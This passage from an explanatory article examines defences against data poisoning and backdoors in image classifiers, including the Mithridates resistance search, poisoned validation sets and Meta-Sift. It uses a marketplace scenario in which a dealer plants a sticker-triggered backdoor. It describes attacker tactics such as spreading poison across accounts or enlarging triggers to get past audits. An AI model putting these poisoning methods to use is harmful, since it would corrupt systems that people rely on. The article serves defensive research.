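Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov summarise this as a three- to fivefold gain with only a slight effect on accuracy. "Slight" understates the effect on CIFAR-10, where the error rate rose from 10.7% to 13.5%, about a quarter more mistakes. On RTE, the loss of 1.3 points could be chance, because it amounts to two answers in a final test of about 166 examples. The gain on CIFAR-10 is also imprecise, because the original settings needed only three pictures. If they had needed four, the gain would have been 4× instead of 5.3×.

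The researchers note that CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the harder tasks, seem easier to poison than Fashion-MNIST and CelebA. Part of this difference may instead come from the size of the training sets. ImageNet and CelebA both needed about 50 poisoned pictures, but ImageNet has eight times as many training pictures, so the same number is a much smaller fraction.

All the image resistance points are far below the dealer's 1%, so if the marketplace's classifier behaved like the image classifiers, the dealer could plant an easy backdoor under either set of settings. The gain matters more against an attacker with a small share of the data, such as the 0.01% of a web dataset that someone could have controlled by buying expired domains. On CIFAR-10, 0.01% is above the original resistance point but below the new one.

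A builder can demand more resistance, but accuracy then falls steeply. On CIFAR-10, a ninefold gain in resistance reduced accuracy from 89.3% to 74.5%, and a gain of about a hundredfold reduced it to 46.9%. With a single-pixel trigger, which is harder to learn, the resistance point was 0.58% at an accuracy of 87.2% and 1.78% at 74.5%. Resisting 1% poison would therefore require a considerable loss of accuracy even when the trigger is tiny.

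Limiting how much data each person can contribute may be easier. If an audit finds that the marketplace's resistance point is 0.1%, or 80 pictures, and the site uses no more than 20 pictures per seller, the dealer needs four accounts to reach it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov recommend such quotas, along with adding data from trusted sources.

### Which settings mattered

For CIFAR-10, the search varied nine hyperparameters. Three are simple regularisers: label noise (changing some training labels at random), gradient noise, and gradient clipping. The search clips the whole batch's gradient, which takes less computation than clipping each example's gradient, the method Hong and colleagues tested, but can't limit the gradient of one unusual picture separately.

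Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov then used a method called fANOVA to estimate how much of the variation in each score comes from each hyperparameter on its own.

| Hyperparameter | Values searched | Importance for accuracy | Importance for resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | SGD, Adam, Adadelta | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Label noise | 0 to 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Batch size | 16 to 256 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 to 2 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
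| Gradient noise | 0.00001 to 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Momentum | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Gradient clipping | 1 to 10 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Weight decay | 0.0000001 to 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Learning-rate schedule | three types | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The choice of optimiser affected accuracy far more than any other setting did. Momentum had the largest effect on resistance, though not by as wide a margin. It had almost no effect on accuracy, so someone tuning only for accuracy would have little reason to pick the value that makes the classifier more resistant.

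The importances for resistance add up to only 0.37, compared with 0.58 for accuracy. The rest presumably comes mostly from combinations of settings. If so, tuning one hyperparameter at a time would miss much of the possible gain.

These figures suggest that the learning rate affects backdoors in central training, but they don't show whether a builder should raise or lower it. Weight decay's low importance may reflect the narrow range of the search, since Cinà and colleagues found large effects from regularisation when they varied λ up to much higher values.

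The nine hyperparameters don't include depth, width or training length. In a small test on Fashion-MNIST, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov let the search change the network's layers and activation functions as well. The resistance point rose almost sevenfold, from 0.028% to 0.192%, while accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. They present this as a toy example, but it suggests that searching over architecture as well as training settings may find more resistant models.

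### The cost to rare classes

A strong penalty can suppress rare but legitimate examples along with poisoned ones, and the settings that Mithridates finds may do the same. To test this, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed 90% of the cats from CIFAR-10, leaving 500, and ran the search again. The more resistant settings lowered accuracy on cats. This is worrying because 500 pictures are still over 1% of the training set, far more than the handful of planted examples that the search is meant to suppress.

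Overall accuracy can hide such a loss. If crossbows make up 500 of the marketplace's 80,000 training pictures and a similar share of its validation set, a 50-point fall in accuracy on crossbows lowers overall accuracy by only 0.3 points. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest collecting more balanced data or adding fairness as a third objective. The marketplace could, for instance, score each configuration on its worst-class accuracy as well as its average accuracy, if the validation set contains enough pictures of every class.

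### Does the resistance carry over to other attacks?

The method is useful only if settings that resist the planted backdoor also resist real ones. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested four other backdoors on CIFAR-10, after strengthening them so that they needed less poison than usual:

- A single dot changes one pixel in the corner.
- The clean-label attack, a version of a published attack called Narcissus, adds a faint pattern only to pictures that already have the attacker's label.
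- The composite trigger moves around the picture and changes size, as a physical object would.
- The mixed-label attack assigns one of two labels, depending on what the picture really shows.

| Backdoor | Original resistance point | New resistance point | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted pattern | 0.006% | 0.032% | 5.3× |
| Clean label | 0.018% | 0.066% | 3.7× |
| Mixed labels | 0.053% | 0.143% | 2.7× |
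| Single dot | 0.194% | 0.588% | 3.0× |
| Composite | 0.256% | 0.776% | 3.0× |

The resistance carried over, though the gains were smaller. The planted pattern also needed the least poison under both sets of settings, as a lower bound should. This is good evidence for these four attacks, but it comes from one dataset, and Narcissus alone can't represent all clean-label attacks. Narcissus doesn't need the victim's model. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov exclude attacks that derive their trigger from knowledge of the model, so the bound may not hold for those.

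They also compare the planted pattern with a "few-shot" backdoor by other researchers, which poisoned 0.08% of a two-class version of CIFAR-10. They call it an order of magnitude weaker than their own attack, which poisoned 0.006%. Two full classes contain 10,000 pictures, so if the few-shot attack used all of them, it poisoned eight, compared with three for the planted pattern. The planted pattern still needs less poison, but its advantage is much smaller in pictures than in percentages.

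The method does not cover targeted attacks. It uses a planted backdoor to measure whether a model learns a rule that applies to new inputs, whereas a model only has to memorise an example or two to misclassify one chosen photograph.

The experiments don't cover indiscriminate poisoning either, and there is reason to doubt that the resistance would carry over. In experiments by Liang and colleagues, a lower adaptation rank protected language models against a backdoor but made them more vulnerable to flipped labels. A search that rewards models for not learning a backdoor could favour such settings. A builder worried about both attacks would have to measure resistance to both, for instance by also flipping some labels in another copy of the training data and checking how far clean accuracy falls.

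### Attackers who respond to the chosen settings

Lachnit and Karame criticise Mithridates for assuming an attacker who trains with the same hyperparameters as everyone else and can't change them in response to the builder's choice. In federated learning, a malicious client can change its hyperparameters this way. The criticism applies to Mithridates' own federated experiment, in which malicious clients could alter their data but not their training. That experiment raised the share of malicious clients needed to backdoor a CIFAR-10 model from 4% to 9%.

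The objection matters less in central training, where the dealer can't influence the settings. The planted backdoor goes through the same training as the dealer's pictures, so the audit measures the right thing.

The dealer can still respond by uploading more poisoned pictures or using a larger sticker. If the resistance point rises from three pictures to 16, the dealer can reach it by uploading 13 more.

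Lachnit and Karame found their recommended federated settings with a two-objective search, making their work a direct successor to Mithridates. They scored honest settings by clean accuracy and by the success of published attacks, and adjusted the malicious settings in response. A genetic algorithm called NSGA-II, which recombines and mutates the best configurations found so far, gave nearly the same results as a full grid search with about half the computation. Optimising the settings separately for each combination of attack and defence gave results close to their general recommendation, which suggests that resistance carries over between attacks in federated learning too.

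Their search accounts for attackers who adapt, but it relies on known attacks. Mithridates doesn't need a known attack, but it assumes that the attacker can't retune. Someone building a federated model could combine the two by planting an easy backdoor on some simulated clients and letting those clients change their own settings.

A search for accuracy and poisoning resistance can also leave out other kinds of robustness. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) studied attacks that alter only the inputs to a finished model, not its training data. Lowering the learning rate made models up to 64% more robust to attacks computed on a surrogate model, while raising it made them up to 28% more robust to attacks that repeatedly query the model itself. They searched for settings that resist both and found the best compromises in distributed training. Mithridates measures neither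 kind of robustness, so a builder who adopts its settings should check whether those settings make the finished model easier to fool without a backdoor.

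## What goes wrong when the validation data are poisoned too?

The marketplace's engineers held out 10,000 of their scraped pictures for validation, and about 100 of these came from the dealer, with the dealer's labels. A model scores higher on this set if it gives those pictures the dealer's labels, so a hyperparameter search can favour settings that make the model learn the poison. Using a trusted validation set avoids this problem, but it still can't reveal a backdoor.

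### How much poison reverses a choice

Suppose a share q of the validation set comes from the attacker. A model with clean accuracy a, which gives the attacker's label to a share g of the attacker's examples, scores

(1 − q)a + qg.

Now compare two settings. B has the higher clean accuracy, by Δ, but A agrees with the attacker's labels more often, by G. A gets the higher score when qG is greater than (1 − q)Δ, which means

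q > Δ/(Δ + G).

In an indiscriminate attack, the dealer might swap the labels of rifles and garden tools. If a model trained with setting A learns the swap completely and one trained with setting B ignores it, G is 1. If the swap also lowers A's clean accuracy by ten points, the threshold is 0.10/1.10, or 9.1%.

A backdoor hardly affects clean accuracy, so Δ may be only half a percentage point. If the backdoor succeeds 98% of the time on A and 4% of the time on B, G is 0.94 and the threshold is 0.005/0.945, or about 0.5%.

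| Attack (invented figures) | Clean accuracy, A and B | Agreement with attacker, A and B | Threshold | Poison in validation set | Measured score, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped labels | 84%, 94% | 100%, 0% | 9.1% | 10% | 85.6%, 84.6% |
| Backdoor | 96.0%, 96.5% | 98%, 4% | 0.5% | 1% | 96.0%, 95.6% |

In both rows, the builder picks A, the worse setting. For the backdoor, 53 poisoned pictures out of 10,000 would be enough to cause this, and the dealer has about 100. If A were also the more accurate setting on clean data, as ResNet-50 was in Cinà and colleagues' comparison, the builder would pick it even without contamination.

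G is large only if the model applies the attacker's labels to poisoned examples it hasn't trained on, which is what a backdoor is designed to make it do. A model that memorises randomly flipped labels can't predict the flips in the validation set, so it gains little from memorising them. Clean-label poison should also have little effect on G, because its labels are correct and a model that ignores the attack will usually predict them too.

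The same formula works for validation loss, with Δ and G measured as differences in loss, but the threshold can be lower. Suppose B gives a stickered weapon only a 1% chance of being "allowed". B's loss on that picture is −ln 0.01, or 4.6, while A's is close to zero. If B's average loss on clean pictures is 0.01 lower than A's, about 0.2% poison is enough to reverse the choice.

### Why random label errors do less harm

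Validation labels often contain accidental errors. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* estimates that, on average across ten popular benchmarks, at least 3.3% of test labels are wrong. For ImageNet, one of the ten, the figure is about 6% of the validation set.

Random mistakes usually leave the ranking of settings intact. Suppose there are K classes, and each label has a probability η of being wrong, with every wrong class equally likely. A model with clean accuracy a then has a measured accuracy of

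(1 − η)a + η(1 − a)/(K − 1).

The second term counts the cases in which the model and the label are both wrong and agree. Measured accuracy rises with true accuracy a as long as the fraction of wrong labels η is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. This limit is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. With ten classes and 40% wrong labels, models with true accuracies of 90% and 80% score 54.4% and 48.9%. The better model still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 5.5, so chance differences between validation sets matter more.

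In *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) extend part of this result to uneven noise, where some classes have more wrong labels than others and some mistakes are more common than others. A perfect classifier has the highest expected accuracy on the noisy labels if errors depend only on an example's true class and, within each class, the correct label is more common than any single wrong one.

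However, the theorem doesn't guarantee the correct ranking of two imperfect classifiers. Suppose half of the marketplace's pictures show prohibited goods, and sellers label 40% of these "allowed" but never make the opposite mistake. Classifier A misses 20% of the prohibited goods and makes no other errors. Classifier B catches all of them but wrongly blocks 10% of the permitted goods. A's true accuracy is 90% and B's is 95%, but on the sellers' labels A scores 78% and B scores 75%. A perfect classifier would score 80% on those labels.

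Chen and colleagues also give an upper bound on a classifier's true error. The bound is the gap between the classifier's noisy score and the best possible one, divided by the smallest difference between the frequency of a correct label and that of a wrong label. For A, this is 0.02/(0.6 − 0.4), or 10%, which equals its true error rate. The guarantee is therefore useful when some setting is close to perfect, and less useful when all of them make many mistakes.

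A second theorem concerns the size of the validation set. For a single classifier chosen in advance and tested on 1,000 noisy examples, there is a 99% chance that the measured score overstates its expected noisy accuracy by no more than 4.8 points. For the bound to hold for 500 settings at once, the margin must be about 7.4 points.

Chen and colleagues used noisy validation labels to decide which epoch's model to keep. They gave 40% of CIFAR-10's training labels random wrong values and held out 5,000 of these noisy examples for validation. The model with the best validation score had 90.1% accuracy on clean test data, compared with 74.2% for the model from the last epoch. On Clothing1M, a set of clothing photographs with real labelling errors, test accuracy was 69.0% when they chose the model using 14,000 clean examples and 69.1% when they used 14,000 noisy ones.

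The result was less favourable on CIFAR-100 when 40% of the labels in each class were moved to the next class in the list and training used no augmentation. The chosen model was slightly worse than the last one, at 41.2% against 42.3%. This kind of noise is closer to an attack because the wrong labels follow a rule that a model can learn.

These results apply to accuracy and may not hold for validation loss. For example, suppose there are two classes and 20% of the labels are flipped. One classifier is 95% accurate and always gives its answer a probability of 99%, while another is 92% accurate and always gives its answer 90%. The first is more accurate on both clean and noisy labels, and its average loss on clean labels is lower, at 0.24 against 0.28. On noisy labels, however, its loss is higher, at 1.07 against 0.65, because it is penalised much more whenever its answer disagrees with the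 label. It is therefore safer to rank settings by accuracy when labelling errors are expected.

### Wrong labels in clusters

Some label errors are neither random nor malicious. For example, many sellers might honestly describe replica pistols as toys. *Hyperparameter Selection under Localized Label Noise via Corrupt Validation* (Inouye, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2017) models such errors by picking examples and giving all of their nearest neighbours the same wrong label. Models of uniform or class-dependent noise can't describe these clusters.

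A cluster of this kind can mislead a search the way poison does. The replica pistols in the validation set have the same wrong label as those in the training set, so a flexible model that learns the mistake scores higher.

Inouye and colleagues choose hyperparameters by adding synthetic label noise to the training data. Rakuten, an online retailer whose product listings supplied some of the test data, reports that the method outperformed standard approaches "in certain settings". The method was designed for accidental labeling errors, so an attacker who deliberately mislabels data might still defeat it.

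### Cross-validation and the test set

Cross-validation on a poisoned dataset doesn't avoid the problem. If the engineers split all 100,000 pictures randomly into five equal parts, each part contains about 200 of the dealer's 1,000 pictures and almost never fewer than 160. Every part is therefore above the 0.5% threshold for the backdoor. Averaging the five scores reduces the effect of chance, but all five are biased towards setting A by about the same amount, so averaging can't remove the bias.

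Splitting the data by seller would help. If all of the dealer's pictures are in the same part, no model is both trained and scored on them. When that part is held out, the model being scored was trained without the sticker, so it labels the stickered weapons "prohibited" under either setting. G is then close to zero, and the poison no longer favours A. This is a deduction from the formula, and it fails if the dealer spreads the pictures over many accounts.

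A test set from the same scrape also contains 1% poison. Setting A would again score about 96.0% and B 95.6%, so the test would seem to confirm the wrong choice. In the example with swapped labels, the test would also overstate the chosen model's accuracy, giving 85.6% instead of 84%.

### What a clean validation set misses

With a trusted set, q is zero and the score is just a, so a backdoor's success rate, g, has no effect on it.

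*Contamination Attacks and Mitigation in Multi-Party Machine Learning* (2019) shows how this could mislead organisations deciding whether to pool their data. In its experiments, some parties contributed records that linked an attribute to a wrong class, such as articles that contained the word "Computer" but were labelled "Baseball". Pooling raised validation accuracy in every experiment plotted, even when a fraction of the records was contaminated, so an organisation that looked only at validation accuracy would have found pooling worthwhile. As the contaminated fraction grew, the gain in accuracy shrank and the model learned the false link better.

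A clean validation set can miss other damage besides backdoors. The attack in *Deferred Poisoning* (2024) aims to produce a model that performs normally in training and validation but is unusually sensitive to small changes in its inputs. In a CIFAR-10 test with standard augmentation, the attack still lowered accuracy, with a poisoned ResNet-18 reaching 76% compared with 81% for a clean one, while robustness on one measure fell by half. A builder without a clean model for comparison might not notice the five-point loss, and would have to test robustness separately to find that it had fallen.

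### Early stopping on poisoned data

With early stopping, the validation score also effectively determines which epoch's parameters the builder keeps, as *Don't stop me now* (2026) points out. Poisoned validation data can therefore affect this choice even if the builder never changes λ or the learning rate.

Early stopping on a noisy validation set can work well when the label errors are random. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) recommends ending training when accuracy on that set starts to fall, and argues that this accuracy reliably predicts accuracy on clean data. Memorising random errors in the training labels doesn't help a network predict the different errors in the validation set, so its validation accuracy falls.

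Poison that follows a rule can delay the fall in validation accuracy. Suppose that between epochs 10 and 20 clean accuracy drops from 96.5% to 96.0%, while the share of stickered weapons the model allows rises from 4% to 98%, as in settings B and A. If more than 0.5% of the validation data are poisoned, the builder will then keep the later, backdoored model. The effect is probably smaller for most backdoors, which networks learn well before the builder would stop, and larger when there is so little poison that the model learns the trigger late.

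*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) compares the test accuracy of the model chosen using noisy validation data with the best accuracy reached during training and the average over the last few epochs. Repeating this comparison on a backdoored dataset, and also recording the backdoor success rate, would measure how much harm the poisoned validation set does.

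### Attacks on automated model selection

Direct experiments on poisoned model selection seem to be scarce. A brief search found none that poisoned only the validation set and recorded which hyperparameters the builder chose, although some may exist. The thresholds above are derivations that nobody appears to have checked against real hyperparameter searches.

The closest experiment concerns neural architecture search, in which a program chooses a network's layers and connections. Coalson, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hard Work Does Not Always Pay Off*, attacked a well-known method called DARTS. To save computation, DARTS trains one large network containing all the candidate operations instead of training every candidate network separately. These operations include convolutions (which extract visual features), pooling (which summarises neighbouring values) and skip connections (which pass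 values on unchanged). DARTS learns a weight for each operation along with the network's ordinary parameters, then keeps the operations with the highest weights.

The researchers first ran the search in reverse to find the worst network it could produce. This network used no convolutions in its main building block and reached 93.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 97.2% for an ordinary search and 96.9% for architectures picked at random. They then altered training images so that the gradients would favour pooling and skip connections over convolutions. After each search on poisoned data, they trained the chosen architecture from scratch on clean data, so any loss of accuracy came from the architecture alone.

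| Poison in the search data | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed attack, using six networks | 97.1% | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Random noise added to pictures | 97.2% | 97.2% | 97.1% |
| Randomly flipped labels | 97.1% | 96.2% | 96.4% |

The computed attack did no more harm than random noise. Coalson and colleagues suggest that its alterations were too closely fitted to particular networks, and that the clean pictures, which favour useful operations, outnumbered the poisoned ones. Flipping labels did more harm. At rates of 5% and 10%, the search chose worse architectures on average than random selection did. In the worst case, the main building block contained only skip connections apart from a single convolution.

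The result that random errors preserve the ranking of settings assumes that finished models are compared by accuracy. It doesn't cover DARTS, which adjusts its architecture by following the gradient of a loss while the network is still training on the same flawed data. Errors can therefore do harm here even though 10% is far below the 90% limit for ten classes. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the harm came from wrong labels in training and how much from wrong labels in scoring. It gives modest evidence that poison can damage automated selection, since the largest loss was one percentage point and each figure is an average of five runs.

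Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, describe the security of automated pipelines that learn from a continuous data stream as "sparsely studied". They poisoned the training stream of five learners that detect attacks on networks of connected devices, but didn't test how the poison affects the choice among the learners.

Their results still show how a selection score can mislead. With 40% of the labels flipped, one learner, a Hoeffding tree, kept its accuracy of 94.2%, while another, leveraging bagging, fell from 89.8% to 19.1%. However, the tree's precision and F1 score, two other performance measures, match those of a program that gives every input the most common label. The tree's accuracy probably held steady because it was ignoring its inputs, yet a search based on accuracy would have chosen it.

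### Finding validation data to trust

The most direct remedy is to get validation data from a separate source. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues mention that a builder may get such data by verifying the integrity of a few sources or by recalibrating the system at set times. The marketplace could photograph goods in its own warehouse. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018) likewise argue in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* that a small set of clean labels is often easy to obtain, and they use such a set to protect the training itself from badly corrupted labels.

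A small validation set may not be precise enough to separate options that perform almost equally well. With 1,000 trusted pictures and an accuracy of about 96%, the standard error of a score is 0.6 points, so chance could easily hide B's half-point advantage over A. With 10,000 pictures from the scrape, the standard error is only 0.2 points, but the dealer's 1% shifts the comparison by almost one point in A's favour. The small clean set is still the better choice, because the dealer doesn't control its errors.

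People could also inspect the scraped validation pictures. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *META-SIFT* with 48 professional data labellers. They made 16 datasets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, poisoned 10% of each with a different attack, and asked the labellers to find the bad examples. The labellers missed about 8% of pictures with only a wrong label and 11% of those with both a trigger and a wrong label. They missed over 86% of clean-label poison, which is almost as bad as guessing, and wrongly rejected 9% of the clean pictures.

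This may be good enough for choosing settings. If the marketplace's staff did equally well, about 11 of the dealer's 100 pictures would remain among roughly 9,000, or 0.12%, well below the 0.5% threshold. Most clean-label poison would get through, but it has little effect on the ranking. Staff might also do better with full-size product photographs than with CIFAR-10's tiny pictures.

Relabelling the pictures could work better than removing them. Suppose staff label all 10,000 validation pictures without seeing the sellers' captions, and correctly mark the stickered weapons as "prohibited". The dealer's pictures then become a test for the backdoor. Setting A gets only 2% of them right and scores 95.1% overall, while B gets 96% of them right and scores 96.5%. Engineers would also find the stickers quickly by checking the pictures where the staff's labels and the captions disagree. This works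 only if the validation data contain the attacker's trigger with a wrong label. The figures are again calculated, not measured.

### Sifting out a clean subset

Meta-Sift, the method that Zeng and colleagues propose, looks for clean examples automatically. It relies on the idea that a model trained only on clean data will have a high loss on poisoned data. The method works roughly as follows:

1. Give every example a weight between 0 and 1, where a high weight means that it belongs in the part used for training.
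2. Train a classifier on the weighted data, then adjust the weights so that the examples left out have a high loss.
3. Repeat this with several classifiers. Show each one randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred versions of the pictures, and average the weights.
4. Keep the examples with the highest average weights in each class.

On CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift selected 1,000 examples under each of twelve attacks, and none of them was poisoned. Five older methods rarely produced a clean set, and in one test, one of them picked seven times as many poisoned examples as random selection. Meta-Sift took about eight minutes on one graphics card. It also selected only clean examples when an attacker who knew the method altered the poison to get past it, though the researchers tried only a few such attacks.

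The method assumes that poisoned examples are a minority in every class. It can also supply only about 5% of the dataset across the attacks tested, and a larger selection may include poisoned examples.

Zeng and colleagues tested the selected examples as input for other defences, not for choosing hyperparameters, which may need a different kind of set. They suggest that their method favours consistent examples that withstand random changes. If so, the selected pictures may be easier than average to classify, and many settings could score close to 100% on them. The set might also lack unusual but legitimate products, such as toy guns with an orange tip. A search on such a set could choose too strong a penalty, because the scores wouldn't reflect the accuracy lost on difficult examples.

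### Changing how the search keeps score

Engineers who have to use contaminated data can at least limit each source's influence. If the 10,000 validation pictures come from 1,000 sellers, the engineers could calculate the accuracy for each seller and average the results. The dealer's weight would fall from 1% to 0.1%, below the threshold for the backdoor. The dealer would need about six accounts to get back above it.

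The builder can also limit the effect of bad data by computing a score on each of several groups of pictures and taking the median, but how well this works depends on the grouping. Random groups would all contain some of the dealer's pictures, so their median would be biased too. If the builder groups the pictures by seller, the dealer affects only a few of the scores. These are standard ideas from statistics, but the same brief search found no tests of them on poisoned validation data.

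None of these changes reveals a backdoor. The builder still needs a planted backdoor for that, as in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's search, which can compute both of its scores from trusted pictures.

### How clean does a trusted set have to be?

A few bad examples in a trusted set have a limited effect on the choice of settings. One picture of a stickered weapon labeled "allowed" in a trusted set of 1,000 can reverse the order of A and B only when B's lead is below 0.09 points, far less than the standard error. But eight such pictures could reverse a lead of almost 0.8 points.

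Other defences can be much more fragile. Zeng and colleagues put poisoned examples into the trusted sets of five of them:

| Defence | Measure | Poison in trusted set | Result with clean set | Result with poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency Detector | poisoned examples found | 1 of 100 | 99.95% | 3.1% |
| MNTD | detection of backdoored models (50% is guessing) | 10 of 1,000 | 99.9% | 62.8% |
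| Neural Cleanse | backdoor success after repair | 30 of 1,000 | 18.8% | 62.7% |
| I-BAU | backdoor success after repair | 8 of 1,000 | 12.6% | 81.8% |
| MW-Net | accuracy with 20% flipped training labels | 20 of 100 | 91.2% | 81.8% |

The first four defences use the trusted pictures as examples of clean data or retrain the model on them, so a few bad pictures can do a lot of damage. MW-Net is closer to hyperparameter tuning because it uses the loss on the trusted set to weight each training example. With a fifth of its trusted labels wrong, it was still 12 points more accurate than training without a defence. Those wrong labels were random, however, and the same number of deliberately chosen ones might do more harm.
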